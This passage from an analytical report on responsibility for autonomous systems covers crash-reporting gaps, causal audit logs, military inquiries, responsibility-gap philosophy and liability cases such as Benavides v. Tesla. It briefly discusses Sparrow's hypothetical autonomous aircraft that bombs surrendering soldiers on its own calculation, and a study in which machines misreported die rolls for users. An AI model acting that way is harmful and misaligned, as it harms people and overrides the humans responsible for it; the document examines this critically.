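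Cruise met regulators the next day. A law firm Cruise later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff did not mention the dragging aloud but tried to show regulators the full video, which internet problems sometimes interrupted. California's motor vehicle regulator said it had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop. Cruise's initial written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

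California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

The law firm attributed the failure mainly to poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Even if this charitable account is right, regulators depended on Cruise to tell them about the car's second movement, which was the most important fact about the crash and the part for which Cruise's software was most clearly responsible. If someone outside the company had automatically received a copy of the full recording, regulators would have relied much less on explanations from Cruise's staff.

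Under NHTSA's current standing order, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and less serious ones monthly. This gives investigators early notice, but companies still write the crash descriptions. Jang compared these descriptions with other fields in the same filings. Of 512 crashes in which the filing named a police agency, at least 237 had descriptions that did not mention the police. Descriptions also left out at least 20 of 112 airbag deployments and 18 of 241 injuries. These omissions aren't necessarily concealment, since the companies recorded the information in other fields. But anyone who reads only the descriptions will think the crashes were milder than they were.

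The order is also limited to crashes. A useful reporting system for autonomous vehicles would include dangerous events such as the school-bus violations, because investigators can learn from them before anybody is hurt.

### Auditing causes automatically

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a record that its owner cannot secretly alter, for groups of machines and software agents that give each other commands. Each sender digitally signs its commands and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The system seals the messages in batches, and the manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same seal, so any of them can detect a later change.

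After an accident, the system replays events with a command removed, or with a missing command added, to see whether the harm still occurs. It then grades each cause:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the number of other things that would have to change before this cause made a difference. If two robots each send a command that would injure a worker by itself, removing one command prevents the injury only if the other is removed too. So k is 1 for each command, and each command's degree of responsibility is one half.

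The grades can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of blame. Suppose that in Tempe either an attentive driver or better prediction software alone would have prevented the crash. Then k is 0 for both failures, and each gets a grade of 1. A court would need some other basis for dividing damages between the driver and Uber. Du and Chen accept that their results should inform human and legal judgement, not replace it. Their system separately checks whether someone broke a duty, so it can report a breach that made no difference to the outcome.

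The method worked well in tests on groups of language models solving maths problems and on simulated incidents modelled on real robot accidents. Its strongest guarantees require software that investigators can rerun exactly, messages that all pass through the recorded channel, and signing keys that nobody has stolen. A car's software might meet the first condition, but investigators cannot rerun a distracted driver to find out what she would have done if a colleague had been sitting beside her.

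Du and Chen point out that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events so that others can trace what happened. This makes logs more likely to exist, but doesn't by itself ensure that they are complete or accurate. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

### Military inquiries

Armed forces usually investigate themselves. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* explains that the law of armed conflict requires states to suppress violations but does not say how they should investigate them. States therefore have wide discretion over what evidence to collect and whether it is enough. Critics have often accused them of calling an incident an accident when it had deeper causes.

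An organisation investigating itself can still be frank, as the US Navy was when it criticised the *Gettysburg*'s captain. But who investigates may affect what they emphasise, as the differing American and British accounts of the 2003 Tornado shootdown suggest.

Outside evidence can correct a military's first account. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The military at first called it a successful strike on a terrorist, and acknowledged the mistake after *The New York Times* reconstructed the driver's day from video and interviews. The Air Force's inspector general, who had not been involved in the strike but belonged to the same armed forces, then found errors but no violation of the law. Other inquiries remain unpublished, such as the US report on the 2026 strike at Minab, in Iran.

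Whether AI contributed to a military strike is harder to establish than whether a self-driving car hit someone. Suppose software marks a van as carrying weapons, an analyst approves the target, and a commander orders an attack that kills a family. A log may record the software's recommendation and the time of approval, but not whether the analyst relied on the recommendation or had already identified the van from drone video. Investigators can rerun the software to see whether it makes the same recommendation, but this won't show what the analyst would have done without it.

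Investigators need to know what the analyst saw, in what order and for how long, and which version of the software was running. Secrecy may keep this information from anyone outside the military. The software may also be so opaque that even its operators cannot tell why it made its recommendation. However, Just Security notes that digital logs could make some decisions easier to trace than they were on paper or by radio.

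Even a proven software error could be isolated or part of a wider problem. To find out, investigators could run the same version of the software on 1,000 images of similar civilian vans. If it marks one as carrying weapons, the fatal error may have been rare. If it marks 200, other strikes that relied on the software need investigating too.

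## Deciding who is morally responsible

Investigators may be able to show that people died because software mislabelled a van and a commander relied on the label, but this doesn't settle who deserves blame.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have been able to affect what happened (the *control condition*), and must have known the relevant facts or been at fault for not knowing them (the *knowledge condition*). A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug that the manufacturer mislabelled lacks knowledge. A driver who ignored a brake warning light for a month has no such excuse, because they could have had the brakes repaired.

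### Two arguments that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn as they operate can leave nobody who meets both conditions. One example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. A more serious example is a robot pet that discovers that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child. The argument has four steps:

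1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge and control of its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns in use follows rules that its makers did not write and often can't inspect.
3. Its operators often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the things it does.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a related argument about weapons. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

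1. A war is just only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the weapon's limits, or if it made a choice they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon chose its own target.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

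Sparrow bases the requirement in the first step on respect. An enemy's life matters enough that someone should answer for taking it, and the enemy's relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Sparrow accepts that war will include some accidental deaths for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that would typically cause such deaths.

### Responsibility for using the machine

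The most common reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. The philosophers Matthias and Sparrow both partly concede this. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. Sparrow says that if programmers disclose that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway.

Sparrow thinks this stops working once a weapon chooses for itself, and compares such weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them to fight do not fully control them, but they are too immature to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army forced abducted children to fight, and Kony is plainly responsible for the people they killed. Kony wanted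 those killings, but Simpson and Müller would also blame someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and lets them drive alone, hoping that nothing happens, because the learner's lack of skill is the reason it was wrong to hand over the keys.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander controls an outcome if, in all similar situations, it would happen if and only if they gave a certain order. Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target and attacks them. On this account, the commander did not control that particular attack, since the same order could have led the drone to bomb something else or nothing at all. But without the order, the drone would have posed no risk to anyone in the region, so the commander controlled that risk and is responsible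 for it.

Having to answer for a risk is different from deserving blame for it. Himmelreich describes the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The leader owes people an explanation and perhaps an apology, but deserves blame only if the decision to send the rangers was reckless or negligent.

This is a good answer to Sparrow's claim about commanders, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose two commanders give the same order with the same information, and one drone finds nothing to attack while the other kills 12 surrendering soldiers. On Himmelreich's account, both commanders are responsible for the same risk, although many people would feel that the second bears more responsibility. Philosophers who accept *moral luck*, the idea that results beyond our control can affect what we are responsible for, could hold the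 second commander responsible for the deaths themselves.

Himmelreich also thinks commanders will usually meet the knowledge condition, because anyone can foresee that a weapon may hit the wrong target. That conclusion is hasty, because something may go wrong with any order. A commander who has read that the drone fails to recognise white flags in poor light knows something far more specific, and is far more to blame for sending it out at dusk. Sparrow's argument would still have some force if a thoroughly tested weapon did something that no test or earlier accident had suggested.

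### Sharing responsibility

Responsibility may also belong to several people at once. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes software that some US units in Iraq used to choose the safest routes for convoys. It recommended a road on which attackers then killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using the road because it was one of the most dangerous in the area, so the data contained no recent attacks there and the software treated it as safe.

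A designer could have prevented this by counting attacks per convoy instead of total attacks. An officer could have asked why a notorious road now had a good rating. Both might deserve blame, and the designer's mistake would not excuse the officer's. Pfaff wants to spread responsibility in this way among the people who buy, design, build and use military AI. But he accepts that the machine could still cause unjustified harm even if all of them did their jobs properly.

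A group can even make a decision that every member opposes. The philosopher Philip Pettit has discussed cases like the following, in which a board approves a weapon if a majority agrees that it meets each of three conditions:

| | Is the software well tested? | Is the crew well trained? | Are there few civilians nearby? | Should we use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
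| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Board's majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pettit argues that a group like this can be responsible as a group. That seems right, since the board could have adopted a better procedure, such as a final vote on the whole question. But its members also went along with the procedure, and they shouldn't be able to avoid questions by blaming the board.

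Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would ensure that somebody answers for each death, but agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. It would be fairer if the same person could prevent the weapon from being used.

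### When errors become rarer

Better reliability affects the people involved differently. Suppose a system makes an error once in 1,000 uses, and the errors are independent:

| | Uses | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 20 | 0.02 | 2% |
| A local commander | 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| The whole army | 10,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The operator has little reason to expect an error in any particular use, but the officials who approve 10,000 uses can be practically certain that errors will happen, even if they can't say when or to whom. Similarly, a factory owner who knows that a machine will maim about one worker a year can't claim ignorance on the grounds that nobody knew which worker it would be. Matthias rejected this kind of reply in a footnote, because statistics on how well most lifts perform don't guarantee against errors, but responsibility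 doesn't require a guarantee.

If engineers reduce the error rate to one in 10,000, the operator's chance of seeing an error in 20 uses falls to 0.2 per cent, which makes it even harder to blame them for not expecting one. Over 10,000 uses, the army expects one error instead of ten. If it responds by using the system 100,000 times, it will expect ten again, and its officials will be as certain as before that some people will be wrongly attacked. Better reliability therefore widens the responsibility gap for the operator, but not necessarily for those who decide how much to use the system.

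Those officials also need to know the error rate. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 error-free tests to support a claim of one error in 10,000. An army that skips the tests is at fault for knowing less about the harm it is likely to cause.

Foreseeing a harm doesn't always make someone blameworthy for it. Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system ought to have its *tolerance level*. Their example is an anti-malarial drug that should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If the drug meets that standard, the company may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, but it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

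Simpson and Müller require that an autonomous weapon expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and to as little risk as is technologically feasible. If the weapon meets this standard and everyone has done their duty, nobody is to blame for the civilians it still kills. They regard this gap in responsibility as acceptable because the civilians are safer than they would otherwise have been. The argument is sound if the weapon does lower the risk to civilians, which Arkin expects but nobody has yet shown.

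A single death also can't show whether a system meets its standard. A system with a true error rate of one in 1,000 will make 15 or more errors in 10,000 uses about 8 per cent of the time, so 15 errors would be only weak evidence that someone had failed in their duty. It will make 20 or more only about one time in 300, so 20 errors would be a strong reason to look for a fault. Whether anyone is to blame for a particular death may therefore depend on how many errors the system has made elsewhere.

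Companies also know more after an accident than they did before it. Perhaps nobody deserved blame for the first Waymo that stopped for a school bus and then drove past it. Once the company knew its cars were doing this, later violations became much harder to excuse.

### Gaps other than blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow concentrate too narrowly on blame. They distinguish four gaps, which raise different questions about the convoy in Iraq:

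| Gap | What is missing | Question about the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Did anyone act wrongly and without an excuse? |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain their own decision | Could the officer say why this road seemed safe? |
| Public accountability | An explanation from officials to the public | Could the Army explain the rating if a contractor had written the software? |
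| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | Did anyone think they should check how the software rated empty roads? |

Closing one of these gaps may leave another open. The Army could punish the officer without giving the soldiers' families an explanation, or give them a full explanation that shows nobody deserved blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations created culpability gaps long before machines could learn, because so many people contributed to each decision. They worry that people who can regularly avoid blame will take less care. A 2025 study in *Nature* by Köbis and colleagues suggests that delegating to a machine can have a similar effect. Participants could earn more by misreporting the result of a die roll. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported it themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they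 could give a machine a general goal, such as maximising profit, and let it report for them. Cheating was probably easier because participants never had to tell the machine to lie.

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because important moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it equally may feel guilty whichever patient lives. Delegating the choice to a colleague only moves the burden to someone else, but delegating it to a machine might remove the burden. We gain this benefit only if we accept that sometimes no person is responsible for the choice.

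This is appealing in the doctor's case, where neither choice would be wrong, though the hospital would still be accountable for the rule the machine followed. It doesn't help with Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, because bombing them was plainly wrong. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) insists that the moral burden of killing must stay with the people who decide to use force. Filler adds that a commander may do wrong by refusing to use AI that could reasonably have reduced harm to civilians.

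### The moral crumple zone

People sometimes blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a failure they had limited power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers stopped providing their usual protection against a stall. A pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle of attack then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again. All 228 people aboard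 died.

French investigators found several causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. The autopilot had handed over control as its certification allowed, so officially it had not malfunctioned, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that had failed.

Elish finds the same pattern at Three Mile Island. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe that workers were trying to unclog on the night of the accident.

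Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display showed that it had not delivered the dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. News reports blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and partly because the story became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

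Some operators deserve part of the blame, so not every blamed operator is a crumple zone. The Uber safety driver in Tempe had broken a clear rule, and Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough time and information to recover. Such operators are treated unfairly because they receive too much of the blame. One way to judge an operator's share is to put other trained people in the same situation in a simulator. If nine out of ten make the same mistake, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the system or the training.

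### How people divide blame

Experiments partly support Elish. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation.

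Other experiments have found that people judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), Liu and Du compared reactions to equivalent crashes caused by either the human driver or the automation. Participants blamed the automation and its creators more than the human. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that when an accident was another driver's fault, participants judged the maker of a self-driving car more liable than a human driver in the same position. The self-driving car stood out to them, so they thought more about what it could have done to avoid the crash.

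These results are compatible. People seem to focus on the human when a human has also made a mistake, and to judge the machine and its maker strictly when there is no such person to blame. The evidence comes from short invented stories with clear facts, which real accidents seldom have. But if the pattern holds, a company could reduce the blame it faces by keeping a person nominally in charge, even one who could do almost nothing to prevent an accident.

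## Assigning legal liability for civilian accidents

Keeping a person nominally in charge can also reduce what a company pays in damages. If a jury decides that the driver should have been watching the road, the company may owe only part of the compensation, or none of it. An injured person can usually claim on one of three bases:

| Basis of the claim | What the injured person must prove | What makes this hard |
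|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, which caused the injury | Many people shaped the system, and each may have acted reasonably |
| Strict product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The defect may lie in software that only the manufacturer can examine |
| No-fault insurance | The insured vehicle caused the injury | It may be unclear whether the car or the person was driving |

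Many countries require drivers to buy insurance, but an ordinary policy pays a victim only if the victim can prove that the driver was negligent. The policy just makes it more likely that there is money to collect. Under a no-fault scheme, the insurer pays even if nobody was negligent.

Lawyers call product liability strict because a manufacturer can owe damages no matter how careful it was, but whether a product is defective often depends on what is reasonable. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) explains Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving it out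 made the product unreasonably dangerous. A manufacturing defect occurs when an individual item departs from its design, such as a car with a badly welded steering column. Every copy of a program is the same, so claims about software nearly always concern the design.

### Why software defects are hard to prove

If a neural network fails to recognise a pedestrian, the victim's lawyer may have no identifiable broken part to show a jury, as they would with a cracked brake pipe. The victim then has to argue that better software was available and would have prevented the injury.

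Suppose a car's software misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and a victim proves that available software would have missed only one in 20,000. If the better software corrects half of these failures and adds no new ones, it would have had an even chance of detecting this victim. In Florida, a claimant must show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, and a judge must rule for the defendant if the probabilities are evenly balanced. The manufacturer could therefore win every such case, even though the better software could have prevented half of the injuries.

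The victim's experts could run the recorded sensor data through the better software to see whether it would have reacted to the pedestrian. Uber did this with its own later software after the crash in Tempe. However, the manufacturer usually holds both the recording and the software, so the result may depend on what a court orders it to hand over.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but it was a driver-assistance system that McGee was supposed to supervise constantly. It limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he pressed the accelerator to reach 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured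 her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had both been standing beside the SUV.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres away, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed an alert. McGee admitted that if he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

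The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot encouraged drivers to stop paying attention and that Tesla should have kept it off roads it was not designed for. The owner's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them use it elsewhere. The car locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention in the three months he owned it. He often pulled over, put the car into park, and then resumed Autopilot. This is strong evidence against Tesla because it doesn't depend on working out what happened inside the software. The company's records showed repeated misuse, and a longer lockout would have been a simple response.

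The evidence on causation was weaker. Mary Cummings, one of the victims' experts, accepted that any claim about whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot was speculative. She also could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently, because the systems depended on each other in ways that were hard to trace. Judge Beth Bloom decided that the claimants did not have to rule out every other possibility before a jury could hear the case.

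She also let the jury consider whether Tesla had adequately warned drivers. McGee hadn't read the manual, which would normally defeat such a claim. But the manual was on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that the warnings were hard to reach. The messages on the main display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning the danger, so the judge regarded them as instructions, not warnings. She rejected the manufacturing-defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. She also rejected a negligent-misrepresentation claim because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said.

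In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest, and valued the injuries at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owed nearly twice the total value of the injuries despite bearing only a third of the responsibility. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

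After the trial, Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the car had no defect. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states support the company. They want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The appeal remains undecided, and Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict in November 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

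### The rest of US law

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, which helped their case. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. A driver who bore two thirds of the fault would recover nothing in most states, but could still collect a third of the damages in a state that reduces them in proportion to fault, such as California.

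No federal statute assigns liability for a self-driving crash. NHTSA sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls, but under federal law a manufacturer that meets the standards can still be liable in state court. Florida treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, but that doesn't by itself make the manufacturer liable for a crash. California requires companies testing or deploying self-driving cars to show that they can cover $5 million in damages. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas now requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles.

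Legislatures can also reduce liability. Electrek reports that a Florida bill would have limited what makers of advanced driving systems owe and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its supporters can reintroduce it.

### The British scheme

Britain separates compensating the victim from deciding who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. If the owner altered the software or failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer can refuse to compensate the owner but still has to pay other victims.

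The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the government for how the vehicle drives. Ministers can fine this company, order it to correct a problem, or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than matching the average driver. The Act also provides for an offence of marketing an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could make people think it can drive itself, so a name like "Autopilot" would probably draw scrutiny.

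The person in the driving seat, called the *user-in-charge*, cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. This immunity should make it harder to use the driver as a moral crumple zone. It ends if the car asks the driver to take over and the time allowed runs out. During that time, the car must keep driving safely and legally, and it must be able to cope if the driver doesn't respond.

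Most of the 2024 Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Private owners therefore cannot yet rely on the full scheme, and someone using driver assistance in Britain is still legally the driver.

### The European Union and Germany

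EU Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules will still govern most cars on the road for years. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Once a victim has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. It must also presume a defect, or a causal link between the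 defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that it introduces through updates or fails to fix with a necessary safety update. Under the old rules, it could argue that the product had no defect when it left the factory. That defence would make little sense for a failure like Waymo's with school buses, which began with an update months or years after the cars entered service. A manufacturer can still avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state removes this defence.

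In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove negligence by people who use AI as well as those who make it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. A victim who blames a taxi company for poor maintenance, for example, must therefore still rely on national law.

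Some national laws are generous to injured people. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, is liable for injuries from its operation without proof of fault, and must insure against this. For automated vehicles, this liability is limited to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident. Since 2021, German law has also allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a *technical supervisor* can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, and the keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

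### A car that hands back control too late

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway at 30 metres per second, or 67 miles per hour, while its owner reads email, as the manual allows. The software fails to recognise a broken-down van ahead. Two seconds before impact, the car sounds an alarm and returns control to the owner. The owner brakes 1.5 seconds later, but the car hits the van and injures a woman standing beside it. Compensation for her injuries would be 3 million in the local currency.

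The car was 60 metres away when the alarm sounded. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needed about 56 metres to stop, so the owner would have had to brake fully within about an eighth of a second. Nobody could have reacted that quickly, so the owner shouldn't bear much of the responsibility.

| | Florida | Britain, under the full scheme | Germany, for a car marketed after 9 December 2026 |
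|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she can claim from | The driver and the manufacturer | The car's insurer | The keeper's insurer or the manufacturer |
| What she must prove | The driver's negligence, or a defect that caused her injury | That the car at least partly caused the accident while driving itself | Against the insurer, that the car's operation injured her. Against the manufacturer, a defect, with the help of presumptions |
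| What the handover changes | The manufacturer can blame the driver, but the jury may reject this | Probably nothing for her | Nothing for her claim against the insurer |

In Florida, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages. If a jury gave the manufacturer 80 per cent of the fault and the driver 20 per cent, the manufacturer would owe $2.4 million and the driver $600,000. If the driver had $50,000 of insurance and no savings, the woman couldn't collect the other $550,000. The verdict in *Benavides* suggests that a manufacturer can still be liable if its system switches off just before impact. The woman would have a stronger case than Benavides's family did, because the manual allowed this driver to look away. But she would still need lawyers, experts and the car's data.

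In Britain, the manufacturer might argue that the owner was driving at the moment of impact. That argument should fail, because the 2018 Act covers accidents that an automated vehicle only partly causes, and the mistake came before the handover. The insurer would pay the full £3 million. The owner would have a strong argument for immunity, because two seconds isn't enough time to take over. The international rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems generally give a driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins an emergency stop. The regulator could act against the company for such a late warning even if nobody had been hurt.

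In Germany, the woman would probably claim from the keeper's insurer first. If she also claimed against the manufacturer, she could ask for the car's logs and argue that failing to detect a stationary van was an obvious malfunction. The driver's slow reaction would not reduce what the manufacturer owed her, although the manufacturer could ask the driver to contribute afterwards. German law also requires the car to give the driver enough time to take over.

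The British and German schemes are better for this victim. Less also depends on who had control during the last two seconds before a crash, which should reduce manufacturers' incentive to have the driving system switch off just before impact.

### Does liability make systems safer?

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the *Benavides* verdict will discourage safety features. It says the victims' lawyers faulted the car for lacking limits on where Autopilot worked, cameras to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It argues that these features were not standard in 2019, and that the extra braking could have made the car stop for imaginary obstacles and cause other crashes. The concern about braking is fair, as Uber's trouble with false alarms shows. The argument about location limits is less convincing, because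 the victims presented evidence that Cadillac's Super Cruise already had them, and US crash investigators had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017.

The Chamber's broader worry has some merit. Suppose a driving feature prevents 100 injuries and causes ten, and each injury costs $1 million. The feature saves the public a net $90 million. But a manufacturer that is liable for the ten injuries owes $10 million, and nobody pays it for the 100 injuries prevented. Unless buyers will pay at least $10 million more in total for cars with the feature, the company may leave it out.

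Too little liability can lead companies to skip safety measures that are worth their cost. If driver monitoring costs $50 million to install across a fleet and prevents $75 million in injuries, a company that expects to pay only a third of the damages would save just $25 million by installing it, and might decide not to. Punitive damages can correct this, but only roughly, because a jury chooses the amount after one accident. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeals court that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products.

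The verdict comes to about $150 for each of the roughly 1.6 million cars Tesla delivered in 2025, a cost unlikely to stop anyone from developing driver assistance. Electrek estimates that the lawsuits facing Tesla could cost it up to $14.5 billion, or about $9,000 per car. Courts are unlikely to award anything near that, but a risk of that size could affect what a company chooses to sell.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether greater liability reduces accidents. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that limiting drivers' liability through no-fault insurance increased road deaths in US states. This suggests that people drive less carefully when they don't have to pay for the harm they cause. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) studied small aircraft after Congress ended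 manufacturers' liability for older planes. It found that the probability of an accident fell by about 14 per cent, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

The aircraft study suggests caution about driver assistance, because making the company pay for every crash could give drivers less reason to stay attentive. The study doesn't apply well to driverless taxis, whose passengers can do nothing to prevent a crash. The company that controls the software should bear nearly all the cost of those crashes.

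Insurance can also reward a manufacturer for preventing injuries. An insurer that covers all of a car's crashes pays for the ten new injuries but saves money on the 100 avoided ones, so it can lower the premium, and buyers may then pay more for the car. In January 2026 the US insurer Lemonade announced that it would roughly halve its price per mile for Teslas while their Full Self-Driving software was in use. Lemonade was willing to bet on lower costs, though it may also have set the price to attract customers to a new product.

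These discounts will be a weak incentive if insurers can't tell quickly whether software has improved. They usually set prices with the kind of weighting that Jang applied to Waymo's crashes in different cities:

estimated claims = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × group average

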